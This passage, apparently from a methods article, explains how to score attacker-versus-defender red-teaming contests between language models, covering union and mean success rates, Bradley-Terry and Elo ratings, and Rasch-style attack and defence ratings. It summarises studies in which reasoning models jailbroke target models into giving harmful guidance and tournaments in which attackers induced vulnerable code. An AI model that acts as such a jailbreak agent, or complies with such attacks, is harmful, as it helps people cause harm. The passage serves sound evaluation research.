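All three rules give the same order, but the numbers are very different. Across all three defenders, attackers won 11.4% of battles, but 15 of the 21 scenarios (71.4%) had at least one successful attack. Missing self-matchups affect a union even more than a mean. Without Opus's attacks on itself, the share of scenarios that Opus lost at least once falls from 33.3% to 9.5%.

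Pooling the successful inputs of several attackers is useful for finding as many weaknesses as possible. Jain and colleagues found that three attackers together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker. But the three attackers also had three times as many battles, so the larger total doesn't mean the group was more efficient.

By the standard of Chouldechova and colleagues, a union of 71% and a mean of 11% can't be compared, because they answer different questions.

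### How a union produced a 97% success rate

The best-known figure of this kind comes from Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. They used four reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each attacker tried to get nine target models to help with 70 harmful requests, in conversations of ten turns. That made 36 pairings, 2,520 conversations and 25,200 target responses. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 judged each response on a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. (The last two judges were also among the nine targets.)

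The overall success rate was 97.14%, meaning that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one attacker got a score of 5 from at least one target. A request counted as a success even if 35 of the 36 attacker-target pairings failed on it. If each pairing succeeded independently on 10% of requests, the overall rate would still be about 98%.

The success rates for individual attackers and targets are unions too. DeepSeek-R1's 90% means it succeeded on 63 of the 70 requests against at least one of the nine targets. Grok 3 Mini succeeded on 61 requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 and Qwen3 235B on 9. Among the targets, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring response to 2 requests, Llama 3.1 70B to 23, o4-mini to 24, GPT-4o to 43, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B to 50 each, and DeepSeek-V3 to 63.

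Two checks confirm this reading. The published 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1, 80.8% to 95.1%, fits a sample of 70 requests. With its 630 conversations as the sample, the interval would be about 87% to 92%. The rates also can't be averages over cells, because the attackers' averages and the targets' averages would then have the same overall mean. The four attackers' rates have a mean of 65.4%, and for the nine targets to match it, the remaining two, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, would need an average success rate of 112%.

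The main results don't include a success rate for each pairing, but the unions limit how high the average over pairings could be. The number of requests on which an attacker beat a particular target can't exceed the number on which it beat at least one target. Likewise, a target can't have lost to a particular attacker on more requests than it lost to at least one attacker. Even with the highest possible figures for Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, at most 1,172 of the 2,520 conversations can have succeeded, so the average success rate over pairings was no higher than 47%.

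The contrast is sharper for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose union rate was 71.43% both as an attacker and as a target. In a comparison of scoring methods, Hagendorff and colleagues report that only 3.1% of the responses in the model's data got the top score. Each conversation had ten responses, so at most 31% of conversations can have included a top-scoring one.

A low average success rate wouldn't mean that the other conversations were harmless, because a score of 5 is a strict standard. DeepSeek-R1's conversations reached an average peak score of 4.0. When asked directly, the targets usually didn't comply. DeepSeek-V3, the most compliant target, gave a top-scoring response to 3 of the 70 direct requests.

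In the version published in 2026, Hagendorff and colleagues added a test with DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker. Only 4 of 900 responses got the top score, but that share isn't directly comparable with the 97.14% success rate, which uses the union rule. The 900 responses correspond to ten requests put to nine targets over ten turns. The four top scores could each belong to a different request, so the success rate by the union rule could be as high as 40%. The average harm scores are a fairer comparison, at 0.89 for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.85 for DeepSeek-R1.

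The choice of summary also changes which attacker ranks first. DeepSeek-R1 leads Grok 3 Mini by 63 requests to 61 under the union rule. By average harm over all turns, Grok 3 Mini leads 2.19 to 1.85, because it kept asking for more after succeeding, while DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped.

### Amazon's adjusted averages

Amazon's tournaments between university teams used averages, but adjusted them to discourage entrants from winning in unhelpful ways. Each of five attackers held 200 conversations with each of five defenders, so all attackers faced the same opposition. According to *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026), an attack succeeded if a program found a vulnerability in the defender's code, or if at least two of three human experts judged that the defender had helped with a malicious request.

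For each matchup, the attacker's score was

attack success rate × diversity / 100.

The diversity score was higher when the attacker's successful conversations shared less wording. An attacker that won 40% of its conversations with a diversity of 50 scored the same as one that won 20% with a diversity of 100. The organisers averaged these scores over the five defenders.

Each defender's score was

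average defence success rate × (utility / 100)⁴.

Utility measured performance on ordinary coding tasks and harmless conversations, and the organisers capped it at the level of the model they had given the teams. Because utility is raised to the fourth power, even small losses lower the score considerably. A defender that stops 95% of attacks but has a utility of 95 scores 77.4, less than one that stops 80% and keeps its full utility. A defender that refused everything would stop every attack but still score low.

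The adjustments didn't remove every incentive to specialise. Most attackers found it easier to make defenders write vulnerable code than to get help with malicious requests, so they concentrated on this in the later tournaments. Goyal and colleagues suggest using the harmonic mean of the success rates for the different kinds of attack, which penalises uneven results. An attacker with rates of 60% and 10% has a mean of 35%, ahead of one with 30% on both. Its harmonic mean is 17%, so the balanced attacker, whose harmonic mean is 30%, would rank higher.

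The rankings also changed considerably from one tournament to the next, especially for attackers. Goyal and colleagues think this was partly because successful attackers revealed their best methods, which defenders then learned to block. They suggest including the scores from every tournament in the final ranking, because if only the last one counted, teams would have a reason to save their best attacks for it.

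## What do Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings add, and can one number cover both roles?

Bradley-Terry ratings account for how strong each model's opponents were, which averages don't. Many AI leaderboards use Bradley-Terry or its close relative, Elo. Both suit contests such as chess, where the two sides do the same job. Attackers and defenders do different jobs, and a single rating for both can be badly wrong or exactly right, depending on what counts as a match.

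### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 formula gives each entrant one rating, s, and sets the log-odds that i beats j to s_i − s_j. The probability of a win is therefore

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)).

If θ_i stands for e^(s_i), this becomes θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j), so an entrant with θ = 4 beats one with θ = 1 four times out of five.

The usual way to find the ratings is maximum likelihood. If i has beaten j w_ij times, the log-likelihood is the sum, over every ordered pair, of

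w_ij × ln(θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j)),

and the best ratings are those that make it as large as possible. *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of tests for AI judges, does this by applying one update over and over:

new θ_i = (total wins of i) / Σ_k [n_ik / (θ_i + θ_k)],

where n_ik is the number of matches between i and k. This is the same as multiplying θ_i by the entrant's actual wins and dividing by the wins its current rating predicts.

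Suppose X beat Y in 8 of 10 matches, Y beat Z in 8 of 10, and X never met Z. If every θ starts at 1, the formula predicts 5 wins for X, 10 for Y and 5 for Z. They won 8, 10 and 2, so the first update gives 1.6, 1 and 0.4. Further updates converge to the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, which matches both sets of results exactly and predicts that X would beat Z 94% of the time.

An average can't supply that prediction. The fit also corrects for unequal schedules, since beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one. As with the additive model, though, when the tournament is complete the fit gives the same order as counting wins, and adds only the size of the gaps between models.

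Only differences between ratings matter, so each leaderboard needs a reference point. Henniger and Poesia set one model's rating to 1000, while Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest chess player's to 0. A rating of 1200 on one leaderboard therefore can't be compared with 1200 on another.

An entrant that has never lost has no finite best-fitting rating, because a higher rating always fits its record slightly better. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by penalizing extreme ratings in the fit it uses to schedule matches.

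### Elo and the order of matches

Elo uses the same curve on a different scale. With ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a tripling of the odds is worth 191 points. After each match, A's rating changes by

K × (S_A − E_A),

where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The step size K is a choice. According to Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, chess commonly uses 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. With K = 32, a win between two players on 1400 moves them to 1416 and 1384.

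If the loser then wins a rematch, each player has one win, but the rematch winner finishes on 1401.5 and the other player on 1398.5, rather than both returning to 1400. This is because the second result was a mild upset, so it moved each rating by 17.5 points. Reversing the order of the two matches would reverse the ranking.

Boubdir and colleagues measured this effect by simulating 1,000 matches between two models and shuffling the order of the results. When one model won 60% of the time, its lead was stable. When the win rate was close to 50%, the two ratings kept crossing, and a single ordering often couldn't show which model was better. They recommend averaging over at least 100 orderings.

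Averaging over orderings doesn't fix a badly chosen K. In another of their simulations, A beat B with probability .75, B beat C with probability .51, and A never met C. C should finish last, about 7 points behind B. With K = 1, C finished 19 points ahead of B even after averaging over 100 orderings, because the steps were too small for the ratings to settle. With K = 16, B finished 8 points ahead of C.

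*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how Elo relates to Bradley-Terry. The slope of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood with respect to one model's rating is, up to a constant, the sum of S − E over all its matches, and an Elo update uses one term of that sum. Elo therefore climbs the likelihood one match at a time, and its ratings never settle because each new match moves them again. A fit to all the results uses the whole sum, so the order of the matches doesn't matter. Once one rating is fixed, the log-likelihood is also concave, so with enough data it has a single peak and every correct fitting method reaches the same ratings.

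The two methods usually agree except on models that are close together. Liu and colleagues applied both to 4,321 human votes on 20 chatbots, averaging Elo over 1,000 shuffles. Elo and Bradley-Terry had almost identical errors in predicting votes (0.1238 and 0.1234), but Elo ranked Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, while Bradley-Terry ranked Vicuna higher. The two chatbots had beaten stronger models equally often, and Vicuna had lost fewer matches. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Elo giving too much weight to Koala's many wins over weaker models.

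Sequential Elo updates ratings after each match, which suits human players because their skill changes and recent matches are better evidence of how they play now. A fixed version of an AI model doesn't improve between matches, so there is little reason to use sequential Elo for a finished cross-play matrix. Elo's 400-point scale is still a convenient way to present a Bradley-Terry fit.

### Treating each attack as a match

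The simplest way to apply a single rating to a cross-play matrix is to treat every battle as a match that either the attacker or the defender wins. Since one role may be easier, the formula needs a role advantage, h:

log-odds that i breaks j = h + s_i − s_j.

If h is positive, an attacker beats an equally rated defender more than half the time. Moving first in a board game can give the same kind of edge. In Dark Hex, where players can't see each other's pieces, the first mover won 61.6% of the 2,424 games that Plomecka and colleagues cite. Between equal players, that win rate would mean an edge of 82 Elo points. Their scheduler can cancel this edge by having each pair play in both orders from the same random starting conditions.

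In an attacker-versus-defender contest, adding h isn't enough, because the single-rating formula still requires a model that attacks better than another to defend better by exactly the same amount. The additive model from the first section has log-odds of α_i − δ_j, and the single-rating formula is the special case in which α_i − δ_i equals h for every model.

In the four-model example, Q breaks this rule as badly as possible, as a joint-best attacker and the worst defender. The table shows what happens when maximum likelihood fits one rating per model and a role advantage to the exact success rates, without self-matchups:

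| Battle | True success rate | Single-rating fit |
|---|---|---|
| Q attacks P | .10 | .19 |
| Q attacks R | .75 | .45 |
| Q attacks S | .50 | .24 |
| P attacks Q | .75 | .76 |
| R attacks Q | .75 | .48 |
| S attacks Q | .90 | .70 |

Q and R get nearly equal ratings, so the formula predicts that each breaks the other a little under half the time, but each actually succeeds three times out of four. The fit greatly understates how well Q attacks R and S and overstates how well it defends against them. It ranks the models P, S, R, Q, so anyone using it to choose an attacker would pick P, which is tied for weakest attacker, and leave Q until last.

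Self-matchups offer a quick way to check whether a single rating fits real data. Under a single rating, the two strengths cancel when a model attacks itself, so every model should have the same success rate against itself. The rates differ in the four-model example and in the matrix that Jain and colleagues published, where models won between 7 and 24 of 105 battles against themselves. That gap is hard to attribute to chance, though Gemini may be especially good at attacking itself, which could explain part of it.

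### Why a single rating works for two-way duels

A single rating works much better if a match consists of two battles instead of one. In a two-way duel, each model attacks the other once. A model wins if its attack succeeds and the other's fails. If both attacks succeed or both fail, the duel is a draw.

Let p_ij be the probability that i breaks j, and suppose the two battles are independent. Then i wins the duel with probability p_ij(1 − p_ji), and j wins with probability p_ji(1 − p_ij). Among duels with a winner, the odds in favour of i are

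[p_ij / (1 − p_ij)] ÷ [p_ji / (1 − p_ji)].

These are the odds that i breaks j divided by the odds that j breaks i. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds that i wins = logit p_ij − logit p_ji.

If attack and defence strengths are additive, the right-hand side is (α_i − δ_j) − (α_j − δ_i), which rearranges to

(α_i + δ_i) − (α_j + δ_j).

This is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, with s_i = α_i + δ_i. One number per model therefore describes the duels perfectly, even when a model's attack and defence strengths are completely different, and that number is the sum of the two. In terms of odds, it is the product of the attack and defence factors:

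| Model | Attack factor | Defence factor | Product | Elo points above Q and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 27 | 27 | 573 |
| S | 3 | 3 | 9 | 382 |
| Q | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When Q and S duel, Q breaks S half the time and S breaks Q nine times out of ten. Q wins the duel with probability .5 × .1 = .05, and S wins with probability .9 × .5 = .45. The odds are 9 to 1 for S, matching the prediction from the products.

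The role advantage doesn't appear in the duel formula because it adds the same amount to both log-odds and the subtraction removes it. Scenario difficulty cancels too, provided both battles use the same scenario and its difficulty shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount. Duels on easy and hard scenarios can then go into the same Bradley-Terry fit without correction.

The rating still can't show whether a model wins through attack or defence. P leads overall despite being a joint-weakest attacker. Q and R tie, although Q's odds of beating any given defender are three times R's, and any given attacker's odds are three times as high against Q as against R. Tripling a model's attack factor and dividing its defence factor by three would not change its average results in duels with a winner. Recovering the two strengths requires the results of the separate battles.

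The duel rating also gives a unit of attack strength (α) the same fixed weight as a unit of defence strength (δ), so whichever varies more in the pool has more influence on the ranking. In the example, defence varies far more than attack, so the duel ranking closely resembles the ranking of defenders.

Duels without a winner are a practical problem when attacks rarely succeed. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 15.2% of its attacks on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 2.9% of its attacks on Opus 4.6. If these battles were paired at random, about 83% of the duels would have no winner, and the fit would use only the other 17%.

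It is tempting to count the rest as draws worth half a win each, as many leaderboards do with ordinary draws. But i's expected score in a duel then becomes

½ + (p_ij − p_ji)/2,

which depends on the difference between two percentages instead of two log-odds. Over a full round-robin, this ranks each model by its average success rate as an attacker minus the average success rate of attacks against it. The exact link to α + δ is gone. In the example, P scores 73% against R and S scores 75%, even though P would win 27 of every 28 duels with a winner against R and S only 9 of every 10. R also moves ahead of Q overall, although the two are exactly level in duels with a winner.

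### Ratings in CodeClash

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a single rating in a contest where both sides have the same job. Two models each edit a program, the programs compete, and the models revise them over 15 rounds. Eight models played 1,680 of these tournaments across six games. The paper fits Bradley-Terry ratings to the tournament results because sequential Elo depends on step size and the order of results. It then puts the ratings on the Elo scale, with an average of 1200.

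Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with a rating of 1389, followed by GPT-5 with 1360 and o3 with 1343. The 29-point lead is small, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 would win only about 54% of its tournaments against GPT-5.

Yang and colleagues tested the ranking with two kinds of bootstrap, each repeated 1,000 times. In one, they resampled the real tournaments with replacement and refitted the ratings. On average, 98.3% of model pairs kept the same order, and the same model came first in 89.6% of the samples. In the other, they simulated new results from the fitted ratings, and these figures were 97.8% and 83.9%.

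A model that wins early in a tournament tends to keep winning, so the rounds aren't independent. Treating each round as a separate match would have made the ratings look more certain than they were, so whole tournaments were resampled instead.

These checks measure how much the ranking depends on luck. They can't show whether one number per model is a good description, and the second kind assumes it is. With enough battles, the four-model example would easily pass both checks and still misdescribe Q. A better check compares the fitted probability with the actual success rate in each cell.

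CodeClash's overall rating also hid large differences between games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated 1641 in Core War but 1248 in poker, where it came fourth.

### Ratings in Game Arena

The Game Arena project has used a single rating for some games and rejected it for another. For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry ratings, which ranged from 1325 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 0 for DeepSeek V3.2. In a November 2026 follow-up, Plomecka and colleagues combined ten games into one Bradley-Terry rating for 39 models. They gave each game equal total weight so games with more matches wouldn't count more.

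The paper lists as a limitation its assumption that one strength can summarise performance across games, and its results show why. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are only 26 points apart overall, at 248 and 222, which suggests an almost even match. But GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 442 points in chess, which predicts that it would score 93% against Claude Opus 5, while Claude Opus 5 leads by 284 in checkers, which predicts a score of 84%. Combining attack and defence into one number can hide a difference between them in the same way.

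Werewolf, which wasn't among the ten games, pits two werewolves against six villagers. The werewolves know each other and try to eliminate the villagers, who try to identify them. One villager, the Seer, can learn a player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect someone. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues decided against Elo as the main rating because, like a raw win rate, it mixes skill with luck in role assignment.

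They had already seen a large role advantage when Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight seats and the villagers won 73.4% of 500 games. Rule changes, including stopping the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row, reduced their win rate to 56.7%. They note that the rate would vary with the model, as expected if models differ in how well they play each side. Self-play therefore measures the role advantage combined with one model's strengths and weaknesses.

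The main rating starts with each model's separate win rates as a werewolf, Seer, Doctor and ordinary villager. These win rates are used in an artificial game with three players. Two players each choose a model and try to get the higher win rate in a role chosen by the third. The third player scores more when the gap between the two models is larger, which shifts weight towards roles that separate the models. The calculation also shrinks uncertain gaps to keep chance results from dominating.

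Its solution is a set of probabilities for the possible combinations of a role and two models. A model's rating is its average advantage over opponents and roles drawn with these probabilities, and the rating splits into a contribution from each role. (The solution is a kind of equilibrium, which a later section explains.)

Across 31,472 games, the ratings of eight models ranged from 0.10% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to −6.78% for GPT-5 mini. The two Gemini models did well on both sides, while GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning had negative contributions as the Seer, which may mean they had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion.

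Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings from the same games, which ranked all eight models in the same order as the role-based method. The role-based method separated the leading models more clearly. Elo gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview 124 points and GPT-5.2 122, with almost identical confidence intervals, while their role-based intervals overlapped only slightly.

The organisers assigned roles at random, which helps explain the matching order, since luck in the roles mostly averages out over so many games. But the Elo ratings couldn't have shown that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was particularly weak as the Seer.

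## How are separate attack and defence ratings estimated?

Two-way duels reveal only the sum of a model's attack and defence strengths. Estimating each one separately means fitting the additive model to the individual battles. With a term for the overall level of success, the model is

logit p_ij = μ + α_i − δ_j,

where p_ij is the probability that attacker i breaks defender j. A higher μ makes every attack more likely to succeed, whichever models are involved. Each model gets two ratings, and a high α doesn't force a high δ.

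### An exam with attackers as the students

Educational testing has long used the same formula, known there as the Rasch model. It is the simplest model in item response theory, a family of methods that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from one table of right and wrong answers. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) gives the log-odds of a correct answer as the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. In a cross-play matrix, the attackers are the test-takers, the defenders are the questions, and a successful attack is a correct answer.

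Truong and Koyejo note that the Rasch and Bradley-Terry models have the same mathematical form. The additive model is therefore also a Bradley-Terry model in which each AI model enters twice, as an attacker and as a defender, and attackers face only defenders. Ordinary Bradley-Terry software can estimate both strengths if the user gives each AI model two names, one for each role.

When attackers i and k face the same defender, the ratio of i's odds of success to k's is e^(α_i − α_k). This ratio is the same for every defender because the defender's strength cancels. If the formula fits the data, a new attacker can face only some of the defenders and still get a rating on the same scale as the other attackers.

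The formula also implies that, for a fixed set of opponents, an attacker's total number of wins contains all the information about its strength. An attacker that wins 20 battles mostly against strong defenders gets the same rating as one that wins 20 mostly against weak ones. The first attacker must also have failed more often against the weak defenders, and under the model, that odd pattern is due to luck.

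Patterns in models' answers that are too unusual to be chance can reveal faulty questions. Truong and Koyejo describe a study that flagged items on nine benchmarks if, for example, models with higher total scores were less likely to answer them correctly. On the benchmark where flagging was most accurate, experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious items were invalid. In a cross-play matrix, the equivalent warning sign is a defender that loses mainly to attackers that do badly against other defenders.

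### Recovering the strengths in the four-model example

The four-model example shows how the method works without any self-matchups. The odds of success are the attack factor divided by the defence factor, and seven of the twelve cells are enough to find all the factors:

1. Against R, P has odds of 1 and Q has odds of 3, so Q's attack factor is three times P's.
2. Against Q, P and R both have odds of 3, so their attack factors are equal.
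3. Against P, Q and S both have odds of 1/9, so theirs are equal too. The four attack factors are therefore in the ratio 1 : 3 : 1 : 3.
4. When P attacks, its odds are 3 against Q, 1 against R and 1/3 against S. R's defence factor is therefore three times Q's, and S's is three times R's.
5. P can't test its own defence, but Q's odds are 1/9 against P and 3 against R, so P's defence factor is 27 times R's.

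Setting P's attack factor to 1 fixes the scale. Since P has odds of 1 against R, R's defence factor is also 1. The other defence factors are 27 for P, 1/3 for Q and 3 for S. These are the true values.

The five unused cells provide a check on the result. For instance, the factors predict that S's attacks on Q succeed with odds of 3 divided by 1/3, or 9, which matches the success rate of .90 in the table. With real data, one set of factors rarely matches every cell exactly, so a computer estimates the factors from all the cells at once by maximum likelihood.

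### What the results can't determine

Setting P's attack factor to 1 was arbitrary. Doubling every attack and defence factor leaves all the odds unchanged, just as adding the same constant to every α and δ leaves every α_i − δ_j unchanged. Once the formula includes μ, every α can increase by the same amount without any change in δ, because a lower μ can cancel the increase.

The usual solution is to make the α values and the δ values each average zero. In the example, μ is then −0.27, which means an average attacker breaks an average defender 43% of the time. Each strength measures how far a model is above or below the pool average.

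A statement such as "S attacks better than it defends" therefore depends on which models are in the pool. S is 0.55 above the average of all four models on attack and 0.27 above it on defence, so attack looks like its stronger side. Without P, an exceptionally good defender, S is 0.37 above average on attack and 1.10 above average on defence, so defence looks stronger even though S hasn't changed.

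A self-matchup shows whether S can break itself more than half the time, but that doesn't settle the question either, because giving attackers extra rounds would raise this rate for every model without making any of them better attackers.

Without the redundant constants, the formula has 2n − 1 free parameters for n models, and a table without self-matchups has n(n − 1) cells. Two models give only two cells for three parameters, so their strengths can't be determined. Three models give six cells for five parameters, which leaves one spare cell to test the formula. Four models leave five spare cells, and eighteen leave 271.

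### A fit to real results

The three-model matrix from *Adaptive Adversaries* is just large enough for this method. Fitting the additive model to its six cells between different models gives the following factors, with the lowest in each column set to 1:

| Model | Relative attack factor | Relative defence factor |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 |

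The fit largely removes the bias that missing self-matchups introduced into the defenders' averages. By those averages, the odds of breaking GPT-5.4 are about 2.5 times the odds of breaking Opus, largely because GPT-5.4 faced Opus's attacks and Opus did not. The fitted ratio is only 1.2.

The single spare cell allows one check of the formula. If the formula is right, the product of the odds for Opus against GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 against Gemini and Gemini against Opus should equal the product for the three reverse matchups, because both products contain every attack factor and every defence factor once. In the data, the first product is 1.6 times the second, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few successful attacks.

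The self-matchups are a harder test because the fit didn't use them. The factors predict that in 105 battles against themselves, Opus would win about 13, GPT-5.4 about 4 and Gemini about 11. They won 15, 7 and 24. The first two predictions are reasonable, but Gemini did far better against itself than its attack and defence strengths can explain. A later section covers this kind of pair-specific effect.

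### Earlier versions in sport

Football statisticians rated attack and defence separately before anyone ranked AI models this way. In *Modelling association football scores*, Maher (1982) gave each team an attack strength and a defence strength, and used these to predict how many goals each team would score. Modern versions usually set the logarithm of a team's expected goals to its attack strength minus its opponent's defence strength, often with an extra term for playing at home. They model the actual number of goals with a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts.

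Maher found that this model described real scores reasonably well, with small systematic errors. Allowing a correlation of 0.2 between the two teams' scores improved the fit. Penn and Donnelly (2022) report in *Analysis of a double Poisson model for predicting football results* that the model's forecasts for Euro 2020 won the Royal Statistical Society's prediction competition.

Separate attack and defence ratings are particularly useful when teams play different opponents. Skripnikov gives the example of American college football, where a team meets 12 opponents in the regular season, mostly from its own conference. A team in a weak conference can therefore have an average that overstates its strength. Missing self-matchups cause a smaller version of the same problem.

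Govan, Langville and Meyer (2009), in *Offense-Defense Approach to Ranking Team Sports*, proposed a simple iterative method. Let A_ij be the points that team i scores against team j, o_i be i's attack rating and w_j be j's defensive weakness. The method starts with every w_j equal to 1 and alternates between two formulas:

o_i = Σ_j A_ij / w_j

w_j = Σ_i A_ij / o_i.

Points scored against a strong defence count for more because dividing by a small w makes them larger. Conceding points to a strong attack hurts a defence rating less. Dividing o by w then gives a single overall rating.

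If A_ij contains odds of success instead of points, this method also finds the true strengths in the four-model example. The table shows the attack ratings after each round, relative to P:

| Round | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.48 | 0.99 | 2.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.93 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Limit | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The first round adds up each attacker's odds and wrongly ranks P above Q, because Q had to attack P, the best defender. The second round already corrects the order by giving Q credit for that harder matchup.

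Maximum likelihood is still the better choice for noisy results. The iterative method gives a cell with five battles as much weight as one with 500, and odds from small cells can be far off or even infinite.

### Cells at 0% or 100%

Maximum likelihood can often handle a cell in which every attack failed, because the two models' other results still provide evidence of their strengths. It fails when the attacks in a whole row or column all failed or all succeeded, because that attacker or defender then has no finite best-fitting strength, like an unbeaten entrant in a Bradley-Terry fit. More generally, the estimates are infinite or undefined if the attackers and defenders can be split into two groups, one of which won every battle between them.

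Such results are common when researchers analyse scenarios separately. In the three-model matrix, GPT-5.4 won no battles as an attacker on 18 of the 21 scenarios, so fitting any of those 18 separately can't give it a finite attack strength.

When the iterative sports method doesn't converge, one solution is to add a small constant to every cell. But even a tiny constant can change the ranking. Govan's *Ranking Theory with Application to Popular Sports* tested this on 341 college basketball teams. Adding 0.01 to every score changed the overall rank of 283 teams, one of them by 82 places. Adding 0.00001 still changed the rank of 43 teams, by up to 19 places. Most pairs of teams had never met, so the constant also filled thousands of empty cells with invented results.

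A ridge penalty is usually safer because it leaves the data alone. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood, the computer maximises

log-likelihood − (1/2σ²) × (Σ α_i² + Σ δ_j²).

The second term penalises extreme strengths, which keeps every estimate finite. Adding it is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any results, that the strengths follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

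However, the estimates now depend partly on σ. Suppose average attackers break an average defender half the time, and one defender survives all 60 of its battles against them. Its estimated loss rate is 4.9% with σ = 1 and 1.7% with σ = 2. We can't tell from the data which is right, because both rates are compatible with 60 straight successes.

The penalty also pulls models with fewer battles further towards the average. With σ = 1, a defender that lost none of 20 battles gets an estimated loss rate of 10.6%, while one that lost 2 of 100 gets 5.0% and ranks higher. This is sensible if the pool resembles the assumed distribution, but it underrates an exceptional defender. Giving every model the same number of battles avoids most of the problem.

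### Letting some defenders separate attackers more sharply

The Rasch model assumes that a stronger attacker has the same advantage in log-odds against every defender. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, drops this assumption by giving each defender a discrimination parameter, a_j:

logit p_ij = a_j × (α_i − δ_j).

When a_j is large, the defender's results depend heavily on the attacker's strength. Suppose two defenders both have δ = 0, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other ½. An attacker with an attack factor of ¼ breaks the first 6% of the time and the second 33%. An attacker with a factor of 4 breaks the first 94% of the time and the second 67%. The first defender is therefore safer against weak attackers and more vulnerable to strong ones.

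As long as every a_j is positive, the attackers' order is the same against every defender. For that order to change, the discrimination parameter has to vary by attacker. An attacker with a high value does very well against weak defenders and very badly against strong ones, so whether it outperforms an attacker with a lower value can depend on the defender.

In the 2PL model with a discrimination parameter a_j for each defender, a win against a defender with a high a_j affects the attacker's rating more. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, warns that two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates. Leaderboard readers could easily mistake this for an error.

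Psychometricians disagree about whether the extra parameters improve the model. Truong and Koyejo describe a Rasch school, which holds that items with different discriminations don't measure the same thing and should be removed. The other side argues that a model should fit the data as they are, and that discarding items that don't fit wastes information.

A small round-robin has too few cells to test the 2PL model properly. With n AI models, the 2PL model has 3n − 2 free parameters, so three AI models give seven parameters for only six cells. Four give ten parameters for twelve cells, and the two spare cells are too few for a serious test of the formula.

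A better fit to existing results doesn't guarantee better predictions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the Rasch model, the 2PL and a version with a third parameter for guessing. On English science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, misfit was .178 for Rasch, .125 for the 2PL and .122 for the guessing version. When the researchers refitted the models to 80% of the AI systems and tested them on the rest, Rasch's errors barely changed, but the two more complex models kept a large bias on MMLU.

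In attack contests, the guessing parameter sets a minimum success rate that even an attacker with no ability would reach. It can therefore account for a judge that wrongly counts some failed attacks as successes, though checking the judge against human labels measures that error more directly.

### Adding scenarios and individual prompts

If the pool fights on several scenarios, a third term can represent how hard each scenario is for attackers:

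logit p_ijs = μ + α_i − δ_j − β_s,

where β_s is the difficulty of scenario s. This corrects for an uneven mix, so an attacker that happened to fight more battles on hard scenarios isn't penalised for it.

The extra term is useful even when all models face the same mix of scenarios, because pooling easy and hard scenarios makes gaps in strength look smaller. Suppose one attacker has nine times another's odds of success on every scenario. They succeed 96% and 75% of the time on an easy scenario, and 25% and 4% on a hard one. Their averages, 61% and 39%, preserve the order but give the better attacker only 2.4 times the other's odds. The fit to the three-model matrix above probably understates the real gaps for this reason.

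When scenarios come in groups, such as coding tasks and email tasks, a hierarchical model can use that grouping. Truong and Koyejo describe one in which each item's difficulty comes from a distribution for its group, so the difficulty estimate for a scenario with few battles can also use data from similar scenarios.

A single difficulty term still assumes that a scenario is equally hard to attack whichever model is defending. The two rerun scenarios from *Adaptive Adversaries* break this assumption, because Opus was by far the weakest defender on one and Gemini on the other. Describing these results requires a separate defence strength for each kind of scenario.

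Researchers can also treat each attack prompt as a test item and each defender as a test-taker. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* with eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. According to their summary, the data covered more than 5,000 questions. For several benchmarks, about ten questions, chosen one at a time based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score, which reduced the amount of testing needed by 97–99%.

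The results also suggest that a single defence rating may not be enough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to explain most of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context. A model can be strong on one factor and weak on another, and a single δ would average them together.

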